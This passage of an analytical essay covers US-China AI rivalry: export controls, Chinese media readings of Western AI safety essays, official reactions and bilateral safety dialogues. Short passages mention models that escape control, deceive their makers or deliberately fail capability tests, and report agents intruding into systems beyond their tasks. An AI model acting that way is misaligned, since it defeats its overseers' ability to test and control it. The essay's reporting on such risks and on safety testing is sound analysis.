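Millwood allows that Beijing might seek dominance if it felt threatened, and an American attempt to build superintelligence first would be such a threat. A purely defensive China could therefore race as hard as an expansionist one. Millwood's reading matters more for what would calm China down than for how hard it would race, because reassurance can work on a government that wants to be safe, but not on one that wants to rule the world.

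In the replies, one reader said that people who don't understand China should avoid loudly predicting that a race is the only way. Another answered that racing gets worse when people hide their intentions, so they should state such views and let others argue with them. The first reader conceded that the rule had been too broad. Someone who had spent a decade in China added that there were too many confident but inaccurate claims about the country to count.

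A related objection is to writing about a country as if it were a single actor. In 2023 an AI safety researcher complained about a newsletter's statement that "China" had protected its access to chips by smuggling them, buying ones just below the legal limit and investing in its own industry. Smugglers, companies and ministries had done these things for their own reasons. Grouping them together as "China" makes it natural to assume they share a plan to win. Writing about countries this way also hides the competition within them. Google, for example, cares more about how many chips Microsoft gets than about how many Alibaba gets.

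Another reader accepted most of this objection but said it went too far, because governments do subsidise chipmakers, restrict exports and care which country's companies have the chips. The two payoff tables above have the same fault as the newsletter, because "China races" could describe either a state programme or two companies in Beijing that the state has barely helped. The tables are still useful for working out what a government would need to believe.

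### Why export controls divide them

These disagreements shape policy on export controls. Many AI safety researchers support the controls because they expect compute to determine who reaches dangerous capabilities first. Chris McGuire, who worked on emerging technology in the Biden administration, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that by 2021 and 2022, officials theorized that scaling laws would hold. That meant models would keep improving predictably as developers used more compute.

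Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the October 2022 export controls to several people, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who later spoke for Anthropic. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap, and said the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted quickly enough. In a paper on possible futures for 2028, Anthropic partly credits the controls for the democracies' lead in compute.

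Astral Codex Ten gives figures to support this view, from an Institute for Progress projection of how much compute each country would add in 2026.

| Situation | American additions as a multiple of Chinese ones |
|---|---|
| Controls with no smuggling | 31 |
| Controls with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 |
| Large direct sales of Nvidia chips to China | About 2 |

The 1 or 2% that safety rules might cost is tiny next to these figures. Astral Codex Ten therefore finds it strange that some people oppose safety rules for fear of China but support selling it chips. Safety researchers have another reason to like chip controls. Technology that reports a chip's location would help stop smuggling, and could later help monitor an international pause.

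Paul Triolo, the China specialist who read the Five-Year Plan's 通用人工智能 as artificial general intelligence, opposes the export controls. His Cairo Review article, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces them partly to "compute governance", or managing AI through its chips. He also describes a zero-sum story behind American policy, in which whoever reaches something like AGI wins. Many China specialists doubt that story, and anyone who does will see less benefit in the controls and give more weight to their drawbacks. An article in Lawfare adds that export controls cannot reach the areas where China is strongest. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and leads in batteries, power generation and robots.

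Critics of the controls often argue that they push China to make its own chips. Astral Codex Ten replies that China would do so anyway, and Beijing's hesitation over importing Nvidia's H200 chips supports this. A better answer to Triolo is to ask where China would be without the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says the race would be much tighter if China had the chips as well as its talent and energy. Jordan Schneider, himself a China specialist, agrees and thinks SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would be ahead of Intel by now. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but Triolo's case would be stronger if it included an estimate.

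Others besides Schneider break the pattern. Scissors and Wong, who both study China, say in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. On the other side, alesziegler, an EA Forum user, thought the arguments against loosening the controls didn't make sense, even though respected people were making them. *On The Adolescence of Technology* backs the controls but says that aggressively adversarial rhetoric about China will lead to worse outcomes.

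People's expectations of AI seem to explain these positions better than their profession does. Transformer notes that there is less reason to cut off China's supply of chips if the race doesn't end at AGI. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, wanted the world to run on American technology. Neither is a China specialist, but both positions favour selling more chips abroad. This explanation is incomplete, because someone who expects nothing dramatic from AI may still want to deny China chips for ordinary military or economic reasons.

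The policy was still unsettled in late 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, and the Commerce Department had introduced a rule to close some of the gaps China had exploited. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* reports that questions about enforcement remained. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and expected something in between. Rhodium is known for analysing the Chinese economy, but it treated recursive self-improvement as central to the debate, so at least some China specialists now judge the controls by the same question as AI safety researchers.

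## What Chinese reactions and direct talks reveal

Anyone who says that China won't slow down is predicting how people there will respond to an American proposal. Some of their responses are already public, because Chinese writers regularly summarise and translate well-known American essays about AGI. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines how mainland Chinese media covered four of them. Duff did the work during a GovAI fellowship, and AI Frontiers, an AI commentary publication, released it in May 2026.

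### Four American essays in Chinese

The study covers 61 primary sources, including technology and finance sites, accounts on the messaging app WeChat, and discussions on Zhihu, a popular question-and-answer site. All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years, and competition between the United States and China is central to each.

| Essay | Main idea | Chinese sources | Likely readers | Share mentioning US-China competition |
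|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Aschenbrenner) | America should stay dominant through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
| "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario in which the two countries race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
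| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

Duff found that 85% of the sources took no position on the essay. The day after Amodei's essay appeared in January 2026, AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, published an earnest summary that called him "gentle and elegant". A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers who discuss where to eat while their car goes off a cliff. State-affiliated bodies mostly didn't join the discussion, though The Paper, a state media outlet, covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

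The coverage was much less complete on China itself. Only 43% of the sources, or about 26, mentioned competition with the United States, usually in passing. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance even with only about 20 sources on each. The difference is probably because "AI 2027" is a story about a race between the two countries, so a summary that leaves out China loses much of the plot, while a writer can present Amodei's list of dangers without repeating what he says about the Communist Party. Even so, AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" with every event involving China removed.

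Editors softened Amodei's essay. A translation by a headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Another account warned in general terms about people misusing AI to seize power, although Amodei had named the Chinese government. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, translated almost the whole essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. Yu similarly softened "Situational Awareness" in a column published in August, after the study. The column presented the build-out of chips and power that Aschenbrenner described as the start of a "national-level" technology competition (国家级科技竞争), without saying which nations were competing.

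Duff thinks that individual writers and editors made these cuts without instructions from the state. Chinese readers can freely open all four originals, and some of the sources did discuss the passages about China. A LessWrong post on the early Chinese coverage of "AI 2027" had also blamed self-censorship. The reports often omitted that the scenario's fictional Chinese lab has less compute than its American rival and steals from it. One reader of such reports suggested that China's authorities might know about their weakness and expect to overcome it early, but nervous editors are a much simpler explanation. Duff's other explanation is that these audiences care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

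### What media coverage can't show

A journalist can summarise Amodei's essay neutrally whether they think it is nonsense or are terrified by it, so a neutral article doesn't show that its writer agrees. The 85% figure therefore doesn't measure sympathy, and Duff's description of the coverage as "serious, sympathetic engagement" has to rest on the tone of particular articles.

The sample also includes only sources that discussed the essays, so it can't show how many outlets ignored them. A million readers is a large audience for an essay on AI risk, but China has more than a billion internet users. Page views don't identify the readers either. The readers could be engineers at DeepSeek, students, or investors curious about Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, whose returns set off a second wave of articles about "Situational Awareness".

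The study covers policymakers least. Duff relies on Sheehan's research into Chinese regulation, which found that academics, journalists and company researchers digest foreign debates and bring them into rulemaking. Duff infers from this that contributors to outlets such as AI Era may have significant influence on officials and on staff at the leading labs. This is plausible, but Duff doesn't trace any idea from a WeChat article into an official document. Six months later, a Party writer warned of an "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*. The idea could have reached the writer through WeChat, a scientific adviser, a foreign conference or their own reading in English.

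Chinese coverage of Anthropic also depends on the subject. *Atlantic Council's Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes coverage that is gleeful in tone. After the US government restricted Anthropic on national security grounds, Chinese outlets pointed out that the company had long promoted in Washington the idea of a Chinese AI threat. A reader could enjoy Anthropic's troubles or suspect its motives and still take its warnings about runaway AI seriously.

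Duff also concluded in May that the Chinese state had no coherent narrative about transformative AI, and that this left room for Western ideas. That was a reasonable reading of articles that seldom treated the subject politically. In September Amodei published another essay, and this time state media responded to him directly.

### The official reply to Amodei

Calls for a slowdown predated September 2026. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require one. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, these statements got some coverage in mainstream Chinese media but drew no official reply and started no major policy debate.

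Even the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, could report American warnings about AI calmly. On 10 September, under a headline about a "doomsday warning", it relayed from Axios a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade (translated by Cowhig (2026) in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*).

Amodei's essay, published two days later, called for pacing, but also for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded with the remark about fearmongering. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script" that only looked like a voice of reason.

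Sheehan and Zhuang think the official pushback was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China. They argue that when someone proposes a technology policy and attacks the Communist Party in the same text, the Party will always respond to the attack. The timing supports them, since months of calls for a slowdown had drawn no official reply until one came with a plan for holding China back. But Guo may have been answering the American government as much as Amodei. On 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xi was also due in Washington within days.

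Guo's actual words were fairly general. In the Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Guo as saying that all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI, and that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would get in the way of global governance. Guo did not mention the speed of AI development or rule out talks. Yet *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that both presidents had rejected a slowdown. It cited Trump's own post saying that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, but for Xi's position it cited Guo's remarks.

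State media made more specific arguments in the days that followed. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, editorials in the Global Times and China Daily said Amodei wanted to hold back Chinese companies and then use the American lead to set up a global safety regime without China. The editorials also accused American companies of smearing China to justify export controls, runaway spending, and regulations that would keep out their American competitors.

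Qi went further and argued that American politicians who oppose a moratorium and executives who want a slowdown both aim to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that no company would really slow down and each just wanted the others to. Li Yong, a trade researcher, saw the call for a slowdown as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. The third expert, Zhou Mi, also works on trade, so the article is a good guide to the line the Global Times wanted to take but doesn't include any Chinese AI researcher's opinion of pacing.

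### Scepticism or rejection?

Sheehan and Zhuang looked for those opinions in the technology and business press and in conversations with members of China's AI policy community. Much of the press coverage was fairly factual, tracking which American executives supported pacing and describing the camps in the debate. Many sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, while others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In conversation, some influential people said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response.

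The difference between scepticism and rejection matters because different things would change people's minds. Someone who doubts that pacing is feasible might reconsider if engineers found a reliable way to verify it. Someone who suspects Amodei of protecting his company's lead might be impressed if American labs slowed down first. Neither would persuade someone who thinks China must never accept a limit an American proposed.

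However, the article gives no counts, only "much", "many" and "some", so a reader can't tell whether five people or fifty expressed interest in pacing. Researchers can hardly avoid relying on private conversations, because a policy adviser in Beijing is unlikely to praise an essay on the record after the foreign ministry has dismissed it. Still, people who agree to talk with an American think tank are probably more open to cooperation than their colleagues. Sheehan also had a stake in the answer, because he had argued in July that the two countries should discuss AI safety. In his and Zhuang's favour, they say plainly that the wider technical and policy community is "in no way embracing pacing", even though this doesn't help the case for cooperation.

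Some senior Chinese experts have since gone beyond scepticism and publicly rejected limits on AI development. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, relays a South China Morning Post report on a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, the laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, so his opinion counts for far more than a telecoms analyst's. He still wanted regulation that makes AI systems trustworthy.

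Other Chinese figures asked for talks with the Americans. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, spoke at a security conference in Beijing on 15 September, the day after Guo's remark. He said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because they increasingly needed to cooperate. Two months later Xi urged Trump to coordinate on AI safety when they met in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

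The claim that China had rejected cooperation on safety is therefore wrong. Chinese officials refused Amodei's terms and showed no public interest in slowing down, but they kept asking for dialogue. Similarly, the November article in *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival but, as jacquesthibs points out, didn't call for a slowdown. It is still unclear how many Chinese experts could be persuaded to support one, and Gao's remarks suggest that some of the most senior would resist.

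### Talks between scientists and former officials

Face-to-face talks let outsiders ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with an editorial. Track 2 talks, between people who hold no government office, have continued through most of the recent rivalry over AI. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass interviews R. David Edelman about sustained dialogue with China. The interview draws on seven years of experience in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. By 2026 participants were discussing shared worries about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the prospects for renewed talks between the governments. Meeting the same counterparts for seven years lets people notice changes in their views that they couldn't see at a single conference.

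The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Andrew Yao helped convene the first meeting, in England in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants signed a statement proposing red lines for AI, under which no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers.

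Such a specific signed statement is unusually clear evidence of what these scientists were willing to support in public, but it doesn't show much about what Chinese companies would accept. Seventeen of those companies signed their own safety pledge nine months later, and it contained no red lines.

Two delegations could also agree on every item of an agenda about catastrophic risks, such as loss of control, without discussing what worries the Chinese side most. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* finds that fear of AI displacing workers has risen sharply over the past two years, and that it extends from ordinary people to the AI policy community and, "as best as we can tell", to high-level officials.

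### The government dialogue and the alert channel

The two governments had held formal talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese side complained there about American technology restrictions, and no second round followed under President Biden. That November, however, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Sheehan writes that the two countries agreed to establish one after the summit, while Lim and Kok report that the leaders discussed it but didn't formalise it. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

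Both governments announced the dialogue and an alert channel within a week. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical apart from one term. The last row of the table comes from later remarks by Bessent, which EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares with China's public summary.

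| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alert channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Areas of work | Checks on advanced models before release; human authority over consequential decisions | None listed |

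The American name is misleading, because "SI" here just means AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his administration says "super intelligence" instead. An AI safety researcher could easily think the governments had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. If so, the agreement didn't affect the Chinese text.

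Bessent described the purpose of the talks in more detail on 10 November, saying in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that they should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expects the two sides to share their best ways of testing advanced models before release. This is close to what Sheehan had recommended in July. Bessent's description gives only the American side's account of the agenda.

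A week later, the alert channel was still little more than an intention. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents should be reported, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Two incidents from the summer show how hard it would be to set a threshold. In June, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. Neither target was Chinese, but China might well want to hear about agents that break into other people's servers, and the United States might not want to tell it. Both incidents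 began inside a company, so Washington could warn Beijing only if the company had told Washington first. Lim and Kok note that the plan doesn't yet involve the private sector.

Analysts disagree about whether a channel needs trust. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, expects results "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that a channel can start without strategic trust, because the two countries only have to acknowledge that both are vulnerable. Sun wants named contacts, an agreed classification of incidents and emergency procedures to help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

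Sun's argument is sound for the design of a channel, but a good design doesn't ensure that officials will use it. After American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks a notification system is easily achievable but asks whether anyone will use it effectively. The first real test will probably be an incident that embarrasses the country that has to report it.

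Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would do "some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs, who found little more detail in China's short record of the meeting. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. This is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons but vaguer, since it doesn't define "major" or say what the human has to do. Any details may not become public until the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

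### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan's proposal for such talks, "AI safety in parallel", assumes that Washington and Beijing probably can't reach binding agreements now. Each government would reduce the dangers of its own AI, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its national security. The most important decisions would then be domestic. Talks would help each side get better at safety and learn what the other is doing.

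The Americans have more experience testing frontier models, including whether they can discover new pathogens or evade an operator's control. The Chinese have four years' experience with rules that require developers to register and test their models. Sheehan says these rules haven't dramatically slowed innovation, although some companies waited months for a chatbot licence in 2023. He doesn't want the United States to copy the Chinese system, large parts of which conflict with American ideas of free speech, but he thinks it could borrow some of the mechanisms.

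Sharing tests carries a risk, because knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone create it. Sheehan would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, so experts would have to judge case by case. Where the details are too risky to share, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss only their general approach to testing.

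The most original part of the proposal is its aim that each side become confident in the other's *understanding* of the technology, its risks and the ways to reduce them. Diplomats usually hope that talks will build trust in the other side's intentions, but Sheehan thinks this is unrealistic. The Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' statements that they take a risk "very seriously", but a long discussion often makes clear whether the officials have thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards.

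A calculation with invented numbers shows why understanding is easier to check. Suppose an American delegate thinks there is a 50% chance that China is seriously testing its models for the ability to escape control. A Chinese official then says that China takes the risk very seriously. The official would say this 90% of the time if the testing were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, since it is easy to say either way. By Bayes' rule, the delegate's estimate should rise only to 90/(90 + 80), or 53%.

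The delegate then asks how the testers distinguish a model that can't do a dangerous task from one that can but deliberately fails the test. Suppose the official could give a good, detailed answer 70% of the time if the testing were real, but only 10% of the time otherwise. If the official does, the probability that the testing is real rises from 50% to 70/(70 + 10), or about 88%. A detailed answer is informative because it is hard to give without having done the testing.

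Even if the Americans were 88% confident that the Chinese are testing their models, they wouldn't know whether the Chinese would stop a dangerous one. Sheehan accepts this, and would combine what the Americans learn in talks with an analysis of China's interests. Talks would still help with the stag hunt problem, in which Washington has to know whether Beijing fears losing control of AI as much as it fears falling behind. An official who can explain in detail how a model might escape probably has at least some fear of losing control.

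The approach is much less useful to someone who wants a slowdown, because confidence in Chinese expertise doesn't show how fast Chinese labs are moving. Sheehan himself says it may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University defends modest aims for political reasons. She told the Associated Press that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create political space just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

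### Selected speakers, expected answers and chips

How much talks reveal depends on who attends. A host that wants to reassure foreigners can send its most worried and best-informed scientist, whatever its agencies are doing. In the example above, if no real testing is happening, this might raise the chance of a good answer from 10% to 50%. The same answer would then raise the delegate's confidence that real testing is happening from 50% to only 58%.

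The same few people also appear again and again. In April 2026 Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, both leading figures in China's AI safety institute, joined Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk from AI. A foreigner who meets them at three events has still heard from only two concerned experts. They are worth listening to, since Xue advises the government, but their views can't be taken to represent those of the industry ministry or the army.

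Participants in government talks are also a selected group, but the choice of delegates is informative. Sending diplomats suggests that Beijing sees AI safety mainly as a matter of foreign relations. Including people who test models, or regulators who could delay a release, would be a better sign. Duff expects technically literate participants to know the Western arguments already, so they could skip the basics. That may be true of engineers who read AI Era, but the study gives no reason to expect it of diplomats.

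Participants may also say what they think their hosts want to hear. The simplest check is to compare their remarks abroad with what they say in Chinese at home, where they have no foreign audience to please. Several of China's senior scientists pass this test, because they have been warning Chinese audiences for years. Long-running dialogues provide another check, because someone who is only being polite will find it hard to answer detailed questions consistently over several years.

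The remaining worry is that China will offer safety talks or tests in exchange for chips. Sheehan recommends walking away if that trade is all Chinese officials want, because a government that tests its models only as a favour to another country will do it badly. If a delegation brings every technical question back to export controls, negotiators can tell that it cares more about chips than about the tests.

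The Shenzhen summit gave little sign of such a trade. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, and that it was ordering few of them anyway. He said the leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. China may have asked for concessions in private, and it gave up very little by agreeing that humans should take part in military decisions. Sharing the results of its safety tests would mean giving up more, and neither government has announced that it will share its results.

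## Methods for analysing Chinese AI together

AI safety researchers and China specialists already have several ways to work on the same evidence, and they can use them without waiting for Washington and Beijing to share test results. There is plenty of published work by which to judge translation and paired research. There is much less for scenario exercises and forecasts that include both kinds of expert, and the best-documented series is mainly about military AI.

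### Shared translation and annotated reading lists

Shared translation takes two readers. The one who knows Chinese puts the original beside the English, marks each term that could be translated differently and explains the choice. The one who knows AI checks whether the English describes something a lab could be doing.

The longest-running example is a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held since October 2019. Participants said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion, that they had found early on that they lacked common definitions. Each team therefore wrote its own glossary instead of trying to agree on a single wording, and they published the two in parallel. At a meeting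 in Munich in February 2025 they proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, said the teams were encouraged by the joint glossary that the five main nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks.

The American half of Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) shows why the exercise is useful. It defines an existential risk as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of the world's population, or immediately makes at least half of global infrastructure or the livable environment unusable, even if only for a time. AI safety researchers usually mean human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's potential. A disaster that knocked out half the world's infrastructure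 for a year would meet the glossary's definition even if nearly everyone survived and rebuilt. American security experts wrote that definition, so this mismatch does not come from a difference between Chinese and American usage.

Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said the aim was to understand why the two sides define terms differently. When they discussed "meaningful human control", for instance, they were also comparing how each country thinks about technology and security.

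A glossary can't clear up every misunderstanding. A senior official told DefenseScoop (2024) about a Track 2 conversation on acceptable error rates, in which a Chinese official asked for "a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25% risk of an accident. He asked in reply what that would cost, and suggested one dead American. The person telling the story still didn't know whether the Chinese official had been joking.

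Annotated reading lists help people who read no Chinese. Volunteers with backgrounds in China studies compiled a long list on China and AI from a six-week discussion group, published it in February 2024 and updated it in June 2025. They grouped the readings by topic, put the most relevant first and added warnings where they knew of problems. For example, they warned that the 2022 report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues on China's advanced AI research misdescribes the research at some large labs. They also objected to its suggestion that China wants AGI for a decisive advantage, because the policies it quotes seem more concerned with market share.

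The notes are opinions, and the volunteers were open about their limits. They spent several hours collecting and checking the readings, but searched only briefly for readings on algorithms, capital and talent. They advised people without Chinese language skills or experience of the country not to form strong views from the list. The list also dates quickly. The June 2025 version came out before the Five-Year Plan called for exploring pathways to AGI and before Zhipu told its shareholders about self-training models.

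Translators also have to find the important texts. In January 2025 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, printed a full-page article on how AGI would change warfare. A partial English translation appeared a year later and contained errors.

### Staged debates

In a staged debate, a writer argues both sides of a disputed claim topic by topic, giving each side's best evidence and the other side's reply. ChinaTalk borrowed the format from an essay about AI scaling to debate whether China is racing to AGI. The writer considered only what China wants, not what it could achieve, and ended with the evidence that would change the verdict, which would be the government or major investors starting to radically centralise resources while changing their tone in public.

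This format stops each side from just piling up quotations. A believer who cites a huge state investment must immediately answer a sceptic who asks what the money is for. Readers who disagree with the verdict can find the exchange they would have scored differently.

But the Believer and the Skeptic were invented characters, so neither could object that the writer had left out their best evidence. No independent judge chose the winner. Two voices also make it hard to represent a mixed answer, such as ambitious labs under a cautious government, which ChinaTalk had to add in its conclusion. A better version would use real opponents, with a China specialist who doubts there is a race writing the case that there is one, and an AI safety researcher who fears a race writing the case that there isn't. Each would then correct the other's account of their own position.

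### Paired teams and fellowships

A collaboration can be as small as two people. Wasil and Durgin collected American and Chinese statements about extreme AI risks, and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated those that had no English version. They used existing translations where they could, which saved work but risked repeating other people's mistakes. They looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that senior Chinese figures acknowledge these risks in public, but not how common such views are. They call their method subjective.

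Fellowships provide a supervisor as well. Oliver Guest suggested the idea for Duff's study of 61 Chinese sources on American AI essays, published by AI Frontiers, then supervised it at GovAI and supplied detailed notes. Qian wrote about Chinese routes to AGI during another GovAI fellowship, with Scott Singer and Anton Leicht as mentors. The fellow can spend weeks on sources that a senior researcher has no time to read, and the supervisor knows which findings would matter to people outside China studies.

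Duff alone decided whether each source was neutral, which is a weakness because someone else might have called some of the breathless summaries sympathetic. To check this, a second reader could classify 20 of the 61 sources without seeing Duff's answers. If the two agreed on 19, the figure of 85% neutral would be fairly secure, but agreement on only 12 would mean that the figure depended heavily on who was reading.

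Travel is another way to pair people. After the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society published observations by three attendees, including Paul Triolo, along with a contribution from Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance as a fellow of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Visitors can see what companies choose to display and hear what people say between sessions, though companies are especially keen to impress at a trade fair.

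### Reading Chinese papers and models together

When the source is a technical paper, the China specialist works out who wrote it, who paid for it and which phrases are there to please officials. The AI safety researcher works out what the experiment did, what it left untested and whether the result supports the paper's claim. If the weights are public, the researcher can also run the model. There are few published examples of the two kinds of expert working together in this way.

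Qian's essay comes closest for papers, because it describes what the Shanghai Innovation Institute's and MiniMax's systems were doing instead of just repeating the official vocabulary. But Qian relied on the organisations' own accounts. Nobody outside MiniMax can easily check how much of its new code AI writes, and a technical partner would want to know how the company measured this.

The nearest example of joint work on models is the testing that the Shanghai AI Lab did with Concordia AI. Elsewhere, researchers tend to use technical testing and China expertise separately. CAISI measured what DeepSeek's V4 could do, while Alex Colville asked Chinese chatbots about Uyghur culture and Taiwan. A joint team could put dangerous requests and political questions to the same model in both languages, repeat each one many times and compare the refusal rates. That would show whether a company had trained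 its model to avoid dissent more carefully than to avoid helping with weapons.

The South China Morning Post once reported that Chinese researchers had connected Baidu's and iFlytek's language models to military systems, and Baidu's share price fell sharply. A rebuttal argued that the researchers' paper described no such connection. The volunteers who made the reading list thought the rebuttal had some merit, though they noted that its publisher has close ties to the party-state. As they understood the paper, the researchers had asked the chatbots for advice about military situations, which anyone with an account could do. Distinguishing that from connecting a model to a weapon takes someone who can read the Chinese and someone who knows what such a connection would involve.

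### Scenario exercises

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is also the best-documented case of Americans and Chinese working through AI scenarios together. According to Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at the Hoover Institution, the teams began with short hypothetical cases, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by accident, and later played full games in person. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident, and put Americans and Chinese on the same team. That made it easier to discuss how to stop an unwanted escalation without first arguing over who was to blame.

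The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios. Schneider found that the differences between their proposals showed what each side feared most, which people may not reveal when asked directly.

Early in the dialogue, each side also wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, thought these were among the most useful documents. A country that believes the other doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to skimp on its own safeguards, and the memos gave participants evidence against that belief. Matt Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" proposal has a similar aim.

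When AGI came up, Ryan Hass had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about when, or even whether, it would arrive. Dong Ting attributed this partly to philosophy, saying that Chinese tradition treats intelligence as endless learning from experience, while Western thought is more comfortable with the idea of knowledge that goes beyond experience. Dong also gave a practical reason, that many Chinese researchers and companies focus on applications. The practical reason is more convincing, because a national tradition can't explain why Liang Wenfeng and Robin Li disagree about AGI. By June 2026 Lu Chuanying, another participant, was calling AGI a matter of "paramount strategic importance" in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

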